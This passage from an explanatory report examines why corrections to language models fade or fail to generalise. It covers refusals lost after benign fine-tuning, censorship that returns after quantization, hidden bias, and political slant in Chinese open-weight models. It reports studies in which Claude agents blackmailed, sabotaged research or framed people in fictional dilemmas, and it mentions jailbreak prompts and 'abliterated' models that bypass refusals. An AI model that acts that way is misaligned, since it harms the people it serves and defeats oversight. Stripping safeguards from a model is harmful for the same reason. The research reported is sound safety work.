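| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
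| Qwen + 256 refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen + 10,000 refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

With full fine-tuning, 100 examples were enough to undo most of the refusal training. Five passes through them in batches of 20 made only 25 updates to the weights. A second dataset of ordinary instructions had a similar effect. A perfect score before fine-tuning gave little protection, and the models with 256 extra refusals ended up worse than the released ones.

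The training also damaged the models' general abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. An organisation would probably notice this and try gentler settings. Qwen's result is more worrying because the damage would be easier to miss. Its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% after 100 examples, while the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 56 percentage points.

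### Slowing the loss

If a few unusual examples cause most of the damage, an organisation could protect the correction by leaving those examples out. Guo and colleagues tested this on the three Llama versions. They trained the models on the 100 ordinary examples whose gradients were least similar to the average gradient of a set of harmful examples. The models then answered between 52.7% and 54.6% of harmful requests, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% after training on random examples.

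A second way of ranking the examples gave rates between 61.8% and 70.6%. For the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals, this method did worse than random selection. Selection worked better in the experiments by Bach and colleagues, where examples with moderate gradients did much less damage than those with large ones, but the two studies used different training settings and attacks. Careful selection can evidently reduce the loss, but it does not reliably prevent it.

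LoRA helped much more, especially with little data. After 100 examples, the released Llama answered 2.4% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than before. After 5,000 examples, it answered 44.8%, while Qwen answered only 9.1%. LoRA also preserved nearly all of the models' general knowledge. However, Guo and colleagues did not check whether the LoRA models learned as much from the new examples as the fully fine-tuned ones, so some of the protection may come from the LoRA models learning less.

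The team also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model towards weights where small changes do not increase the loss much. It lowered the rate after 100 examples from 63.6% to 32.7% for the released Qwen, but only from 75.4% to 63.3% for the released Llama. After 5,000 examples it made little difference to either.

Repairing the refusals was easier than protecting them. After training on 100 examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Without more training, starting the answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama version trained on 10,000 extra refusals, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version trained on 256.

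Guo and colleagues infer that the model still recognises harmful requests after benign fine-tuning but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. They decoded the model's activity at each layer and found that signals for refusing still grew towards the end of the network, but those for complying grew larger. They also copied the last layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the difference between the two signals. The copying result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last layer's activity directly determines the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal no matter where in the network the damage had occurred.

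The hospital has good reason to keep the examples that produced the original correction, because they make it easy to restore. The engineers could mix some of them with the appointment letters during training, or train on them again afterwards. But they would know the model needed repair only if they repeated the bias test.

### Do biases return as easily as refusals?

Guo and colleagues did not measure bias in any of their experiments, and there is reason to think that refusals are unusually fragile. Every ordinary instruction example shows the model complying with a request, so even benign data directly trains it away from refusing. Training on appointment letters does not work against fair referrals in the same way.

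The team also fine-tuned Qwen to answer questions about a set of news articles, which raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4. After further training on the same 100 ordinary examples that destroyed its refusals, the model still scored 37.9, so it kept most of what it had learned. Knowledge of news articles isn't a correction of bias either, but the result shows that not everything learned in fine-tuning is as fragile as refusals.

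Bias corrections could be harder to preserve than refusals because ordinary text contains stereotypes, so benign data can teach a model the associations that someone had removed, as Liu and colleagues found with BERT. The change may be slow and hard to notice, since a model that refers slightly fewer women with chest pain looks much the same as before, unlike one that starts explaining how to make a weapon. The hospital therefore cannot use the refusal experiments to predict how much of its correction will survive a year of updates. But those experiments do show that a model can lose a trained behaviour after very little harmless training, which is reason enough to test again.

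### The censorship that came back

Quantization can undo a correction without any new training data. The best-known case involves DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that refused to discuss many politically sensitive subjects or repeated the official line on them. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained the model to remove this censorship and called the result R1 1776.

According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and used them to build a multilingual system for detecting prompts that led to censored answers. It used this system to collect 40,000 user prompts. The hardest part was finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to these prompts, and Perplexity did not disclose its sources.

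The company then tested the result on a fixed set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with human annotators and language models judging whether the answers were evasive or sanitised. It also released a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version built on Meta's Llama. According to Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, retraining reduced that version's censorship score from 80.53 to 0.2, while scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. By these measures, the retraining was one of the most successful corrections of an inherited bias on record.

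Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested the 70B model at full precision, which stores each weight in 16 bits, and in an 8-bit version. Their method gets a model to list topics it avoids, then checks whether it refuses them. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic, and Taiwan and Tibet, none of which the full-precision model refused.

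When the researchers asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision model reasoned about the question and described the protests, while the 8-bit model produced no reasoning and said it could not answer. In the 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, nearly every refusal in the researchers' sample also followed an empty chain of reasoning. Quantization therefore seems to have brought back DeepSeek's own censorship, since general damage to the model would be unlikely to reproduce such a specific pattern.

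Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision model during development but deployed the quantized one, so its customers got the censored version. Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals from the company's online service, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that it was running the quantized model. The company had corrected the problem by 8 April 2025. The fixed benchmark may not have been why the company missed the censorship, because the researchers' broader search also found no political censorship in the full-precision model.

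This case is limited evidence because it concerns a single model, and Rager and colleagues do not report how the 8-bit version scored on Perplexity's own test. A topic counted as refused if the model declined at least half of a handful of requests about it, so the ten groups do not show how often the model refused users.

### Why rounding might undo a correction

Research on unlearning suggests a likely mechanism. Unlearning means training a model to forget particular material, such as private or copyrighted text. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested methods that remove knowledge while trying to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

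Quantization rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest weight in the block. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at four bits and 0.00625 at eight. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. At four bits both values round to 0.3, and the change disappears. At eight bits they round to about 0.319 and 0.331, so the change survives.

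Unlearning methods generally make small changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that these methods use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B. Many weights in the original and unlearned models therefore become identical after rounding.

Part of a small change survives rounding. If a change is a tenth of a step, roughly one weight in ten will cross to the next multiple and so move by a whole step. The remaining correction is concentrated in fewer weights and mixed with random error. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a higher learning rate and updating only the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This reduced the problem, but the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

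Several people proposed similar explanations for R1 1776 in an online discussion, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*. One suggested that retraining had changed the weights by less than a rounding step. Another pointed out that DeepSeek had trained R1 in an 8-bit format, so quantization might partly return the model to its original state. The second explanation fits the full-size R1 better than the 70B model, which is based on Llama.

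Rounding is also a less obvious explanation for R1 1776 than for unlearning, because an 8-bit step is a sixteenth the size of a 4-bit one. For rounding to be the cause, Perplexity's changes to the weights would have had to be very small, or the new behaviour very sensitive to error. The 70B model's weights from before and after Perplexity's retraining are public, so researchers could measure the changes directly.

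### Quantization and social bias

Broader studies suggest that what happened to R1 1776 is not typical of 8-bit quantization. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) quantized ten instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in five ways each. They compared the models' answers before and after on 13 bias datasets, about 5.1 million answers in all. About 2% of the overall bias measures changed significantly with 8-bit quantization, compared with 9% to 13% with the four 4-bit methods. Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones.

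The significant changes were about as likely to reduce bias as to increase it. If quantization generally undid corrections, bias should have increased more often than it decreased. But these models had been through ordinary post-training, which often removes little social bias, so there may have been little correction to undo. The study does not include deliberately debiased models, which would be the closest comparison with R1 1776.

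*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) is more pessimistic, finding that quantization can increase stereotyping and unfair decisions and that stronger quantization makes both worse. Quantization had less effect on toxicity and sentiment. Models that reasoned better were less biased overall, but this did not offset the effects of quantization. The two studies used different models and tests, and both found more change with stronger compression.

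Average scores can miss much of this change. Hua and colleagues found that up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even when the overall score did not change significantly. That figure comes from a dataset of open-ended conversations and includes some errors by the model that judged the answers. On a multiple-choice dataset, the rate was still 13% to 14%.

The effects also varied between groups. In the quantized versions of Qwen2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% while those about men rose by 7%. The paper's most extreme figures, a fall of 14.1% and a rise of 18.6%, come from two different models, although readers of the abstract could think they come from one.

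Answers were most likely to switch when the model had been uncertain. On most datasets, fewer than 2% of confident answers changed, compared with 10% to 20% of very uncertain ones. When the team trained models to be less certain, more of the models' answers switched after quantization. This suggests that uncertainty helps cause switching, although the training may have changed other things too.

A correction that only just tips the model towards the right answer may therefore be easy to lose. The hospital's model might recommend urgent referral with a probability of 51% for a woman and 95% for a man with the same symptoms. A test that records only the preferred answer would show equal treatment for both, but a small rounding error could change the woman's result and leave the man's the same. The testers should record the probabilities as well as the answers, and run all 500 pairs on the compressed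 file that the staff will use.

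## How far a correction reaches beyond the examples it was trained on

A correction can fail without any change to the model if people use the model for something the fine-tuning examples did not cover. Many different changes to the weights would improve the model's answers to those examples equally well. One might stop the model from playing down women's symptoms in any context. Another might only teach it to give matching answers when a question states the patient's sex. Training on the hospital's 500 pairs could produce either change, because every description in them states the patient's sex.

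### Prejudice that direct questions miss

Post-training seems to reduce some open prejudice. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the instruction-tuned and preference-trained models did.

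In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a text only hints at the writer's race. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English or standardised American English and asked what the writer was like. In one version, they paired 2,019 tweets with translations into the other dialect to keep the meaning the same. For each adjective x, such as "lazy", they compared P(x | v(t)), the probability of x after a prompt v that contains the text t, between the two dialects.

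When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant", but the strongest associations with African American English were all negative. This prejudice also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of the standard dialect. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of the standard dialect. The researchers also tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing does not adequately explain the stereotypes.

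To see what training with human feedback changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the open stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05, but that of the dialect stereotypes did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). The researchers point out that common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

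OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training between the two models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback. The paper warns that models trained with human feedback have stronger hidden prejudice, but the increase it measured was not significant. Its evidence better supports the narrower claim that the correction improved what the models said about African Americans and had no clear effect on how they judged the dialect.

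Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar gap with tests adapted from psychology. GPT-4 did very well on standard bias tests. On ambiguous questions that invite a stereotyped guess, for instance, it correctly answered that there was not enough information 98% of the time. The team then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a list of words and asked them to assign each word to one of two people or groups. With Julia and Ben as the names, and words about weddings and offices, the score is

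bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete stereotype. If six of Julia's seven words are about weddings and six of Ben's seven are about offices, the score is 0.71.

In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of, for example, Julia and Ben, then decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The researchers used 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average across the eight models, both tests showed significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. In GPT-4, each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7.

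Much of this bias depended on asking the model to compare two people. GPT-4's decisions were less biased when the team asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. The hospital's 500 pairs present one patient at a time, so they could miss a bias that appears when a nurse asks which of two patients should have the last urgent appointment. A link between associations and decisions is also easier to find in this study than it might be in practice, because the researchers built each decision around the same stereotype as the matching word test.

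### When the model does not recognise the subject

All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested had already been through post-training, so the tests could not show what post-training had changed. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) ran similar tests on both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. Its 9,232 prompts covered associations between Black people and negative words, guilt or weapons. Direct prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotyped association, and indirect prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with other words.

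Agreement with the stereotypes fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the tuned one. But on the indirect prompts, stereotyped matches rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. Some of this rise could be because the tuned model followed the instructions more consistently.

The researchers suspected that the tuned model was treating "black" and "white" as colours. To test this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the model's internal activity for these words into another prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activity from the tuned model's indirect prompts pushed the answer towards colour about as strongly as activity from prompts that explicitly mentioned colour. Activity from prompts with typically Black or white names pushed it towards race. In the base model, neither meaning had a clear advantage.

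This fits the behaviour of the 70B model, which made stereotyped matches only 38.5% of the time when the prompts used names. It seems to have learned to avoid racial stereotypes in contexts it represents as being about race. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That includes linking the colour black with the word "agony", which arguably isn't racism, so the figure of 91.4% probably overstates the model's prejudice against people.

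The hospital could face a clearer case of the same problem. Its examples may teach the model to take care when a question begins with "a 54-year-old woman", but that care may not carry over to a long referral letter that reveals the patient's sex only through a first name or a past pregnancy. To check, the testers could rewrite some of the 500 pairs so that only such details reveal the patient's sex.

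### Bias in medical decisions

In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) adapted the tests by Bai and colleagues to medicine and ran them on ten models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and six sizes of Qwen3. The average association score was 0.38, and the highest scores were for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56). GPT-4o almost always matched "non-compliant" with African American patients and "compliant" with white patients. In the decision tests, 66.4% of valid answers followed the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model.

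Strong associations did not always lead to biased decisions. Socioeconomic status had the lowest decision bias of the six categories, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is completely stereotyped. GPT-4o had the maximum association score for health insurance, but its decisions slightly favoured disadvantaged patients. Jia and colleagues credit post-training for this, though they did not compare the models with their base versions.

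The paper's account of how associations affect decisions is unreliable. According to the abstract, stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the paper's analysis of DeepSeek's model shows the reverse. For gender, each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by 0.055, a 94.5% reduction. The researchers suggest that obvious bias triggers safety training while subtler bias gets past it. Miscoding one of the variables would also produce this pattern.

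A short instruction to be fair and impartial lowered GPT-4o's average association score by 0.26. The hospital could try this at almost no cost, but it should check the effect on real tasks, because such instructions can also backfire. When *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked four untrained models to review and correct their own answers, the models' average scores across tests of fairness and general reasoning fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points.

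Jia and colleagues tested general-purpose models between May and July 2025, so their results do not cover models released in 2026 or show whether medical fine-tuning reduces or worsens these biases. The doctors' examples could improve the model's judgement of symptoms without changing its associations about compliance. If past case notes describe some groups as difficult patients more often than others, training on those notes could strengthen the stereotype. The hospital can find out by running the same association and decision tests on its model before and after fine-tuning.

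### From English to other languages

Most datasets for correcting bias are in English. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on English data and evaluated them in up to 20 languages. One dataset, Panda, had 95,000 sentences, including versions altered to counteract stereotypes. The other had 1,100 preference pairs for DPO training.

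Training on Panda nearly always reduced social stereotypes in other languages, but the models also became much worse at answering questions and at replying in the language of the prompt. DPO on the small dataset reduced bias consistently only in the two Aya models, which are designed for many languages, and it made their writing in other languages less fluent. In a separate experiment on toxic language, Llama 3.1 stopped giving a toxic continuation of a German prompt after training in English, but it also stopped writing in German.

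The correction generally carried over less well to languages for which the models had probably seen little text, such as Maltese and Catalan. For toxicity, a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, correlated moderately with the improvement in every model except the Aya ones. The evidence for stereotypes is weaker, because the correlation was significant for only one model and the test covered just eight languages besides English. The correction also worked poorly in Spanish on that test, so similarity to English does not ensure that it carries over.

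A fall in measured bias can also come from a loss of ability. Training Llama 3.1 on the Panda dataset reduced bias in English mainly for age and gender, which the dataset covers. In other languages, it also reduced most kinds of bias that the dataset does not cover. The correction may have reached further in those languages, or the model may have been answering more randomly.

None of the bias tests in this study was in Polish, so the hospital cannot infer from them how its correction will work for Polish-speaking patients. It could have Polish-speaking clinicians translate the 500 pairs and check both the quality of the answers and how they differ between men and women. Translation alone may not be enough, because the tests Neplenbroek and colleagues used came mostly from English and could miss stereotypes specific to another culture. A model's political censorship can also vary with the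 language of the question.

### From one kind of bias to another

Correcting a model's treatment of one group might worsen its treatment of another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four debiasing methods on ten models. Each of the 160 experiments targeted stereotypes in one category (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured the effect on all four, giving 640 measurements.

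The main measure combined bias with coherence:

score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

L is the percentage of examples in which the model ranks a meaningful continuation above an irrelevant one. S is the model's stereotype score, where 50 is neutral. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases. Of the measurements of untargeted biases, 31.5% became significantly worse.

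A lower score does not necessarily mean more bias. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If debiasing brings S to a perfect 50 but lowers L to 70, the score falls to 70 even though the measured bias is gone. Chand and colleagues also report changes in S alone, and by that measure some interventions reduced the targeted stereotype while increasing another. But the headline figure of 31.5% includes models that only became less coherent.

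The methods were also quite crude. Two removed a direction associated with the bias from the model's internal activity, one added an instruction to the prompt, and only one, BiasEdit, changed the weights. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype in 72.5% of its runs, but the other three did so in fewer than half of theirs. Many runs did not reduce the targeted stereotype, so they could not show whether reducing one bias increases another. The religion test had only 78 examples, which may partly explain why its scores varied so much.

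None of the four methods was ordinary fine-tuning, and a result from Feng and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning can do less damage. They trained a model to recognise and revise biased reasoning, using 20,000 annotated examples in the first stage. After that stage, the model scored 12 points higher than Qwen3 8B on a fairness test based on credit decisions, but 1.9 points lower on one based on toxic comments. After further training, it scored higher than Qwen3 8B on five of the six fairness tests and only 0.3 points lower on the other.

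The hospital should test for more than the bias it set out to correct. For example, if doctors write hundreds of training cases about younger women with heart disease, the model might start to rate older men's cases as less urgent. The testers could write similar pairs of cases that differ in age, disability, ethnicity or a combination of these, for conditions where the difference should not affect urgency.

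### Training on reasons and on different situations

The most detailed evidence on how to extend a correction beyond its training examples concerns dispositions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models. In the main tests, Claude acted as an agent in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

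The researchers think this happened because nearly all of Claude's earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tool use. That training did not carry over to situations where Claude acted on its own, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. In one test, Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a different name, which suggests that the safety training was partly specific to a character called Claude.

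They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets.

| Added training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

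Training on ten thousand examples of good behaviour in situations almost the same as the test made surprisingly little difference. Adding reasons helped much more. Training on examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with about a twenty-eighth as much text.

The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall result in a broader automated audit of its conduct, whereas training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Training on cases that resemble a test can therefore mislead someone who relies on that test, because it improves the test result without removing much of the problem.

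The experiment does not fully separate the effect of including reasons from the effect of other improvements in the answers. The researchers gave the model extra instructions to make it discuss values, and these may have improved its answers in other ways. For the advice data, Claude also rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so advice on different situations was not enough to produce a large improvement.

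Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, also from Anthropic, who tried many datasets and highlighted the ones that worked best. Their first attempt, which used similar dilemmas without reasons, is a good example of the problem Lindsey describes.

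*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in simulated conversations with many turns, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic cautions that audits in simulated conversations only approximate real misbehaviour, and that the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

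Some evidence suggests that a similar approach works for stereotypes. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 431 examples that used "black" and "white" ambiguously and answered with factual statements about race. The examples did not ask the model to match words, yet stereotyped matches fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. Training only the earlier layers also reduced agreement with open stereotypes, from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on a separate question-answering test, from 46.5% to 26.4%. Training all the layers reduced this agreement further, to 0.5%, but that model failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, up from 0.7% before training.

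These results suggest that the hospital's doctors should do more than write the correct level of urgency for each case. They could also explain why a symptom matters equally in men and women, or why a real medical difference justifies different treatment, and include tasks such as advising a junior doctor or criticising a biased referral. They should exclude at least one kind of task, such as writing discharge letters, from the training data. The model's performance on that task would give a better estimate of how far the correction reaches than its performance on new cases that resemble the training cases.

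## Attempts to remove state censorship and slant from Chinese open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models are the best-documented real case of attempts to correct a base model without having seen its training data. Several companies have retrained these models to remove political censorship and official messaging, but the published results seem to conflict. In 2026, one research group tested models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese models, and found official messaging in all of them, while other teams reported reducing it by more than 90%.

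### Where the censorship sits

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The models from China refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. These gaps shrank on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets cannot fully explain them. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was smaller than the one between models from China and the others. Pan and Xu compared models at a single point in time, and they caution that their study does not show that regulation caused the censorship.

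Regulation still seems the most likely cause of the censorship and slant. *Guided Intelligence*, a February 2026 China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, says that before a company can offer a model to the Chinese public, it must file the model with the country's internet regulator, explain how it vetted the training data, and supply at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that make the model cut its answer short. A standards committee under the regulator has also published sample test questions, including one about how to promote democracy in Taiwan.

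A company can meet such requirements by filtering answers on its own servers or by training the model to give different ones. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, seems to do both with its Kimi K2 Thinking model. The version on its website started to answer some questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan from international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids that filter but still gets what the model learned in training, and the downloadable version gave answers close to the government's position.

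Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 themselves and showed, in *R1dacted*, that its weights also contain censorship. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, leaving out any that one of three other models treated as unsafe. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but for these prompts it left the reasoning empty. It then gave a stock positive statement about China in 97.3% of cases and refused in the other 2.7%. For example, it answered a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement with a paragraph that called Taiwan an inalienable part of China.

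These percentages describe prompts that the team selected because R1 censored them, so they don't show how often R1 censors political questions in general. Ordinary web text does not contain empty reasoning sections, so R1 probably learned this pattern of censorship in post-training, even if the phrases came from its pretraining corpus. Naseh and colleagues also bypassed the censorship in about 98% of their samples with a specially designed prompt. Much of the censorship may therefore suppress answers that the model can still give.

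### Steering without refusing

Counting only refusals would have missed nearly all the censored answers in Naseh's collection. Colville and colleagues build their report around this problem. They distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from guidance, which selects and frames the information people receive. They call guidance "hard propaganda" when a model repeats official slogans and flatly states the government's position. They call it "soft propaganda" when a model plays down or discredits criticism and puts favourable material first, which is harder to notice.

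Most people tested for censorship by asking about the Tiananmen Square massacre, which Qwen2.5 would discuss in several languages. It still followed the party line on human rights in Tibet and on religious freedom. After R1's release, developers published "abliterated" versions of DeepSeek's models, in which they had suppressed the internal signal for refusing. These versions answered more questions, but their answers still contained official guidance.

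Soft propaganda is also harder to prove. The researchers asked the online version of Kimi to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and it kept suggesting a study tour of southern Xinjiang run by two universities, one of which has worked with the regional government on publicity aimed at foreigners. The recommendation may have been guidance, or it may have reflected what the model's web search returned. The researchers say they could not establish exactly why the online and downloadable versions differed.

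Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found the same shift, on a larger scale, from refusing to steering. For Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, he asked Chinese and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China. DeepSeek's latest model often refused, but other recent Chinese models rarely did, and often endorsed official positions instead. Some were openly critical of China. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered "Yes" when he asked whether China violates human rights, and cited the United Nations among others.

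The same model can also give different answers in different settings. Ozerov found that Chinese models favoured the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. They usually favoured it less when a system prompt placed them at a US company or when they ran as coding agents. Forcing them to answer yes or no changed the results, sometimes substantially, and made them more likely to reason about what the tester expected.

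In November 2025, CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, measured how much Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in different languages. When it answered a set of questions in Chinese, the model agreed with an average of about 26% of the talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but it measures agreement rather than refusal to answer.

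The low English figure is consistent with the official-sounding English answers that Colville and colleagues collected from the same model, because a model can agree with few talking points on average and still give the official answer on the most sensitive subjects. The hospital could infer little from a low English average about what a Chinese-speaking patient or public health officer will read.

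### Products built on Chinese models

An inherited slant can spread widely because many organisations build on these models. Qwen has been downloaded more than 3 billion times, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (October 2026). Colville and colleagues found that developers used one small version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to build over 2,800 models in October and November 2025. Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (2026) reports that Airbnb's customer service runs on Qwen, Thomson Reuters' in-house model is derived from it, and the coding company Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey have built models on Kimi.

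Colville and colleagues tested several products of this kind. Abeja, a Japanese company, built a model on Qwen2.5 for factories, offices and remote areas, with a 100 million yen grant from the Japanese government. When the researchers asked in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations alongside China's denials. One answer said that Alibaba Cloud had developed the model and included the sentence "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." When asked about the disputed Senkaku Islands, the model acknowledged that Japan occupies them. When the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it replied that the islands had belonged to China since ancient times.

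NurAI is a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia that Zetrix, a Malaysian company, built on DeepSeek-V3 with help from DeepSeek's team. When asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer. When researchers mistyped "its" as "it's", the chatbot answered that Taiwan had always been part of China. In Malay, it objected to supporting Taiwan's democracy, saying that the Islamic perspective recognises the One-China principle. Fine-tuning had apparently added religious language to the model's answers without changing its position on Taiwan.

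The researchers also tested models from Bespoke Labs, a Californian start-up that builds on both Qwen and DeepSeek, and most of these kept the official line too. A Singaporean model built on Qwen3 repeated propaganda in some languages but not in others.

The report's main conclusion is that none of the ten companies' models was completely free of official guidance. Colville and colleagues describe their study as qualitative. They repeated each prompt three times and analysed the wording of the answers, which shows what forms guidance can take but not how often a user would encounter it. Three repetitions are also too few to establish that an apostrophe caused NurAI's change of answer, because a model's replies vary between runs.

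Not every slanted answer comes from the base model. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 gave the facts about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English, but described the same information as unreliable when asked in Arabic. The Chinese government has no obvious reason to train a model to protect the Emirates in Arabic, so the slant more likely came from the local developers or from Arabic text. Zetrix also runs an AI centre jointly with a Chinese provincial government enterprise, and may not have wanted to remove the Chinese government's position from its model.

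Abeja wanted a model that was good at Japanese and NurAI wanted one that gave Islamic guidance, so their training data probably contained little about Xinjiang or Taiwan, and the models' answers on those topics still came from earlier training, as in the fair-trade experiment. These products are good evidence that fine-tuning for another purpose can leave political slant in place, but weaker evidence about deliberate attempts to remove it. Colville and colleagues tested some models whose developers had tried to remove it and found that none had removed the state guidance entirely, which they attribute to the cost of retraining.

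### Removing the slant on purpose

Companies that have tried to remove the slant report much larger effects. Interpretic AI and Hirundo published modified Qwen models in October 2026. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, examines both. Nous Research released Arete-27B in November and describes it in *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026). All three companies have an interest in good results because they publish the models they tested, and Hirundo also evaluates and fixes models for customers.

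| Company | Original model | What it counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | Censored answers to 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Censored, biased or propagandist answers to its own 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3.6-35B | Censored or party-aligned answers on the same benchmark | 89.8% | 2.8% |
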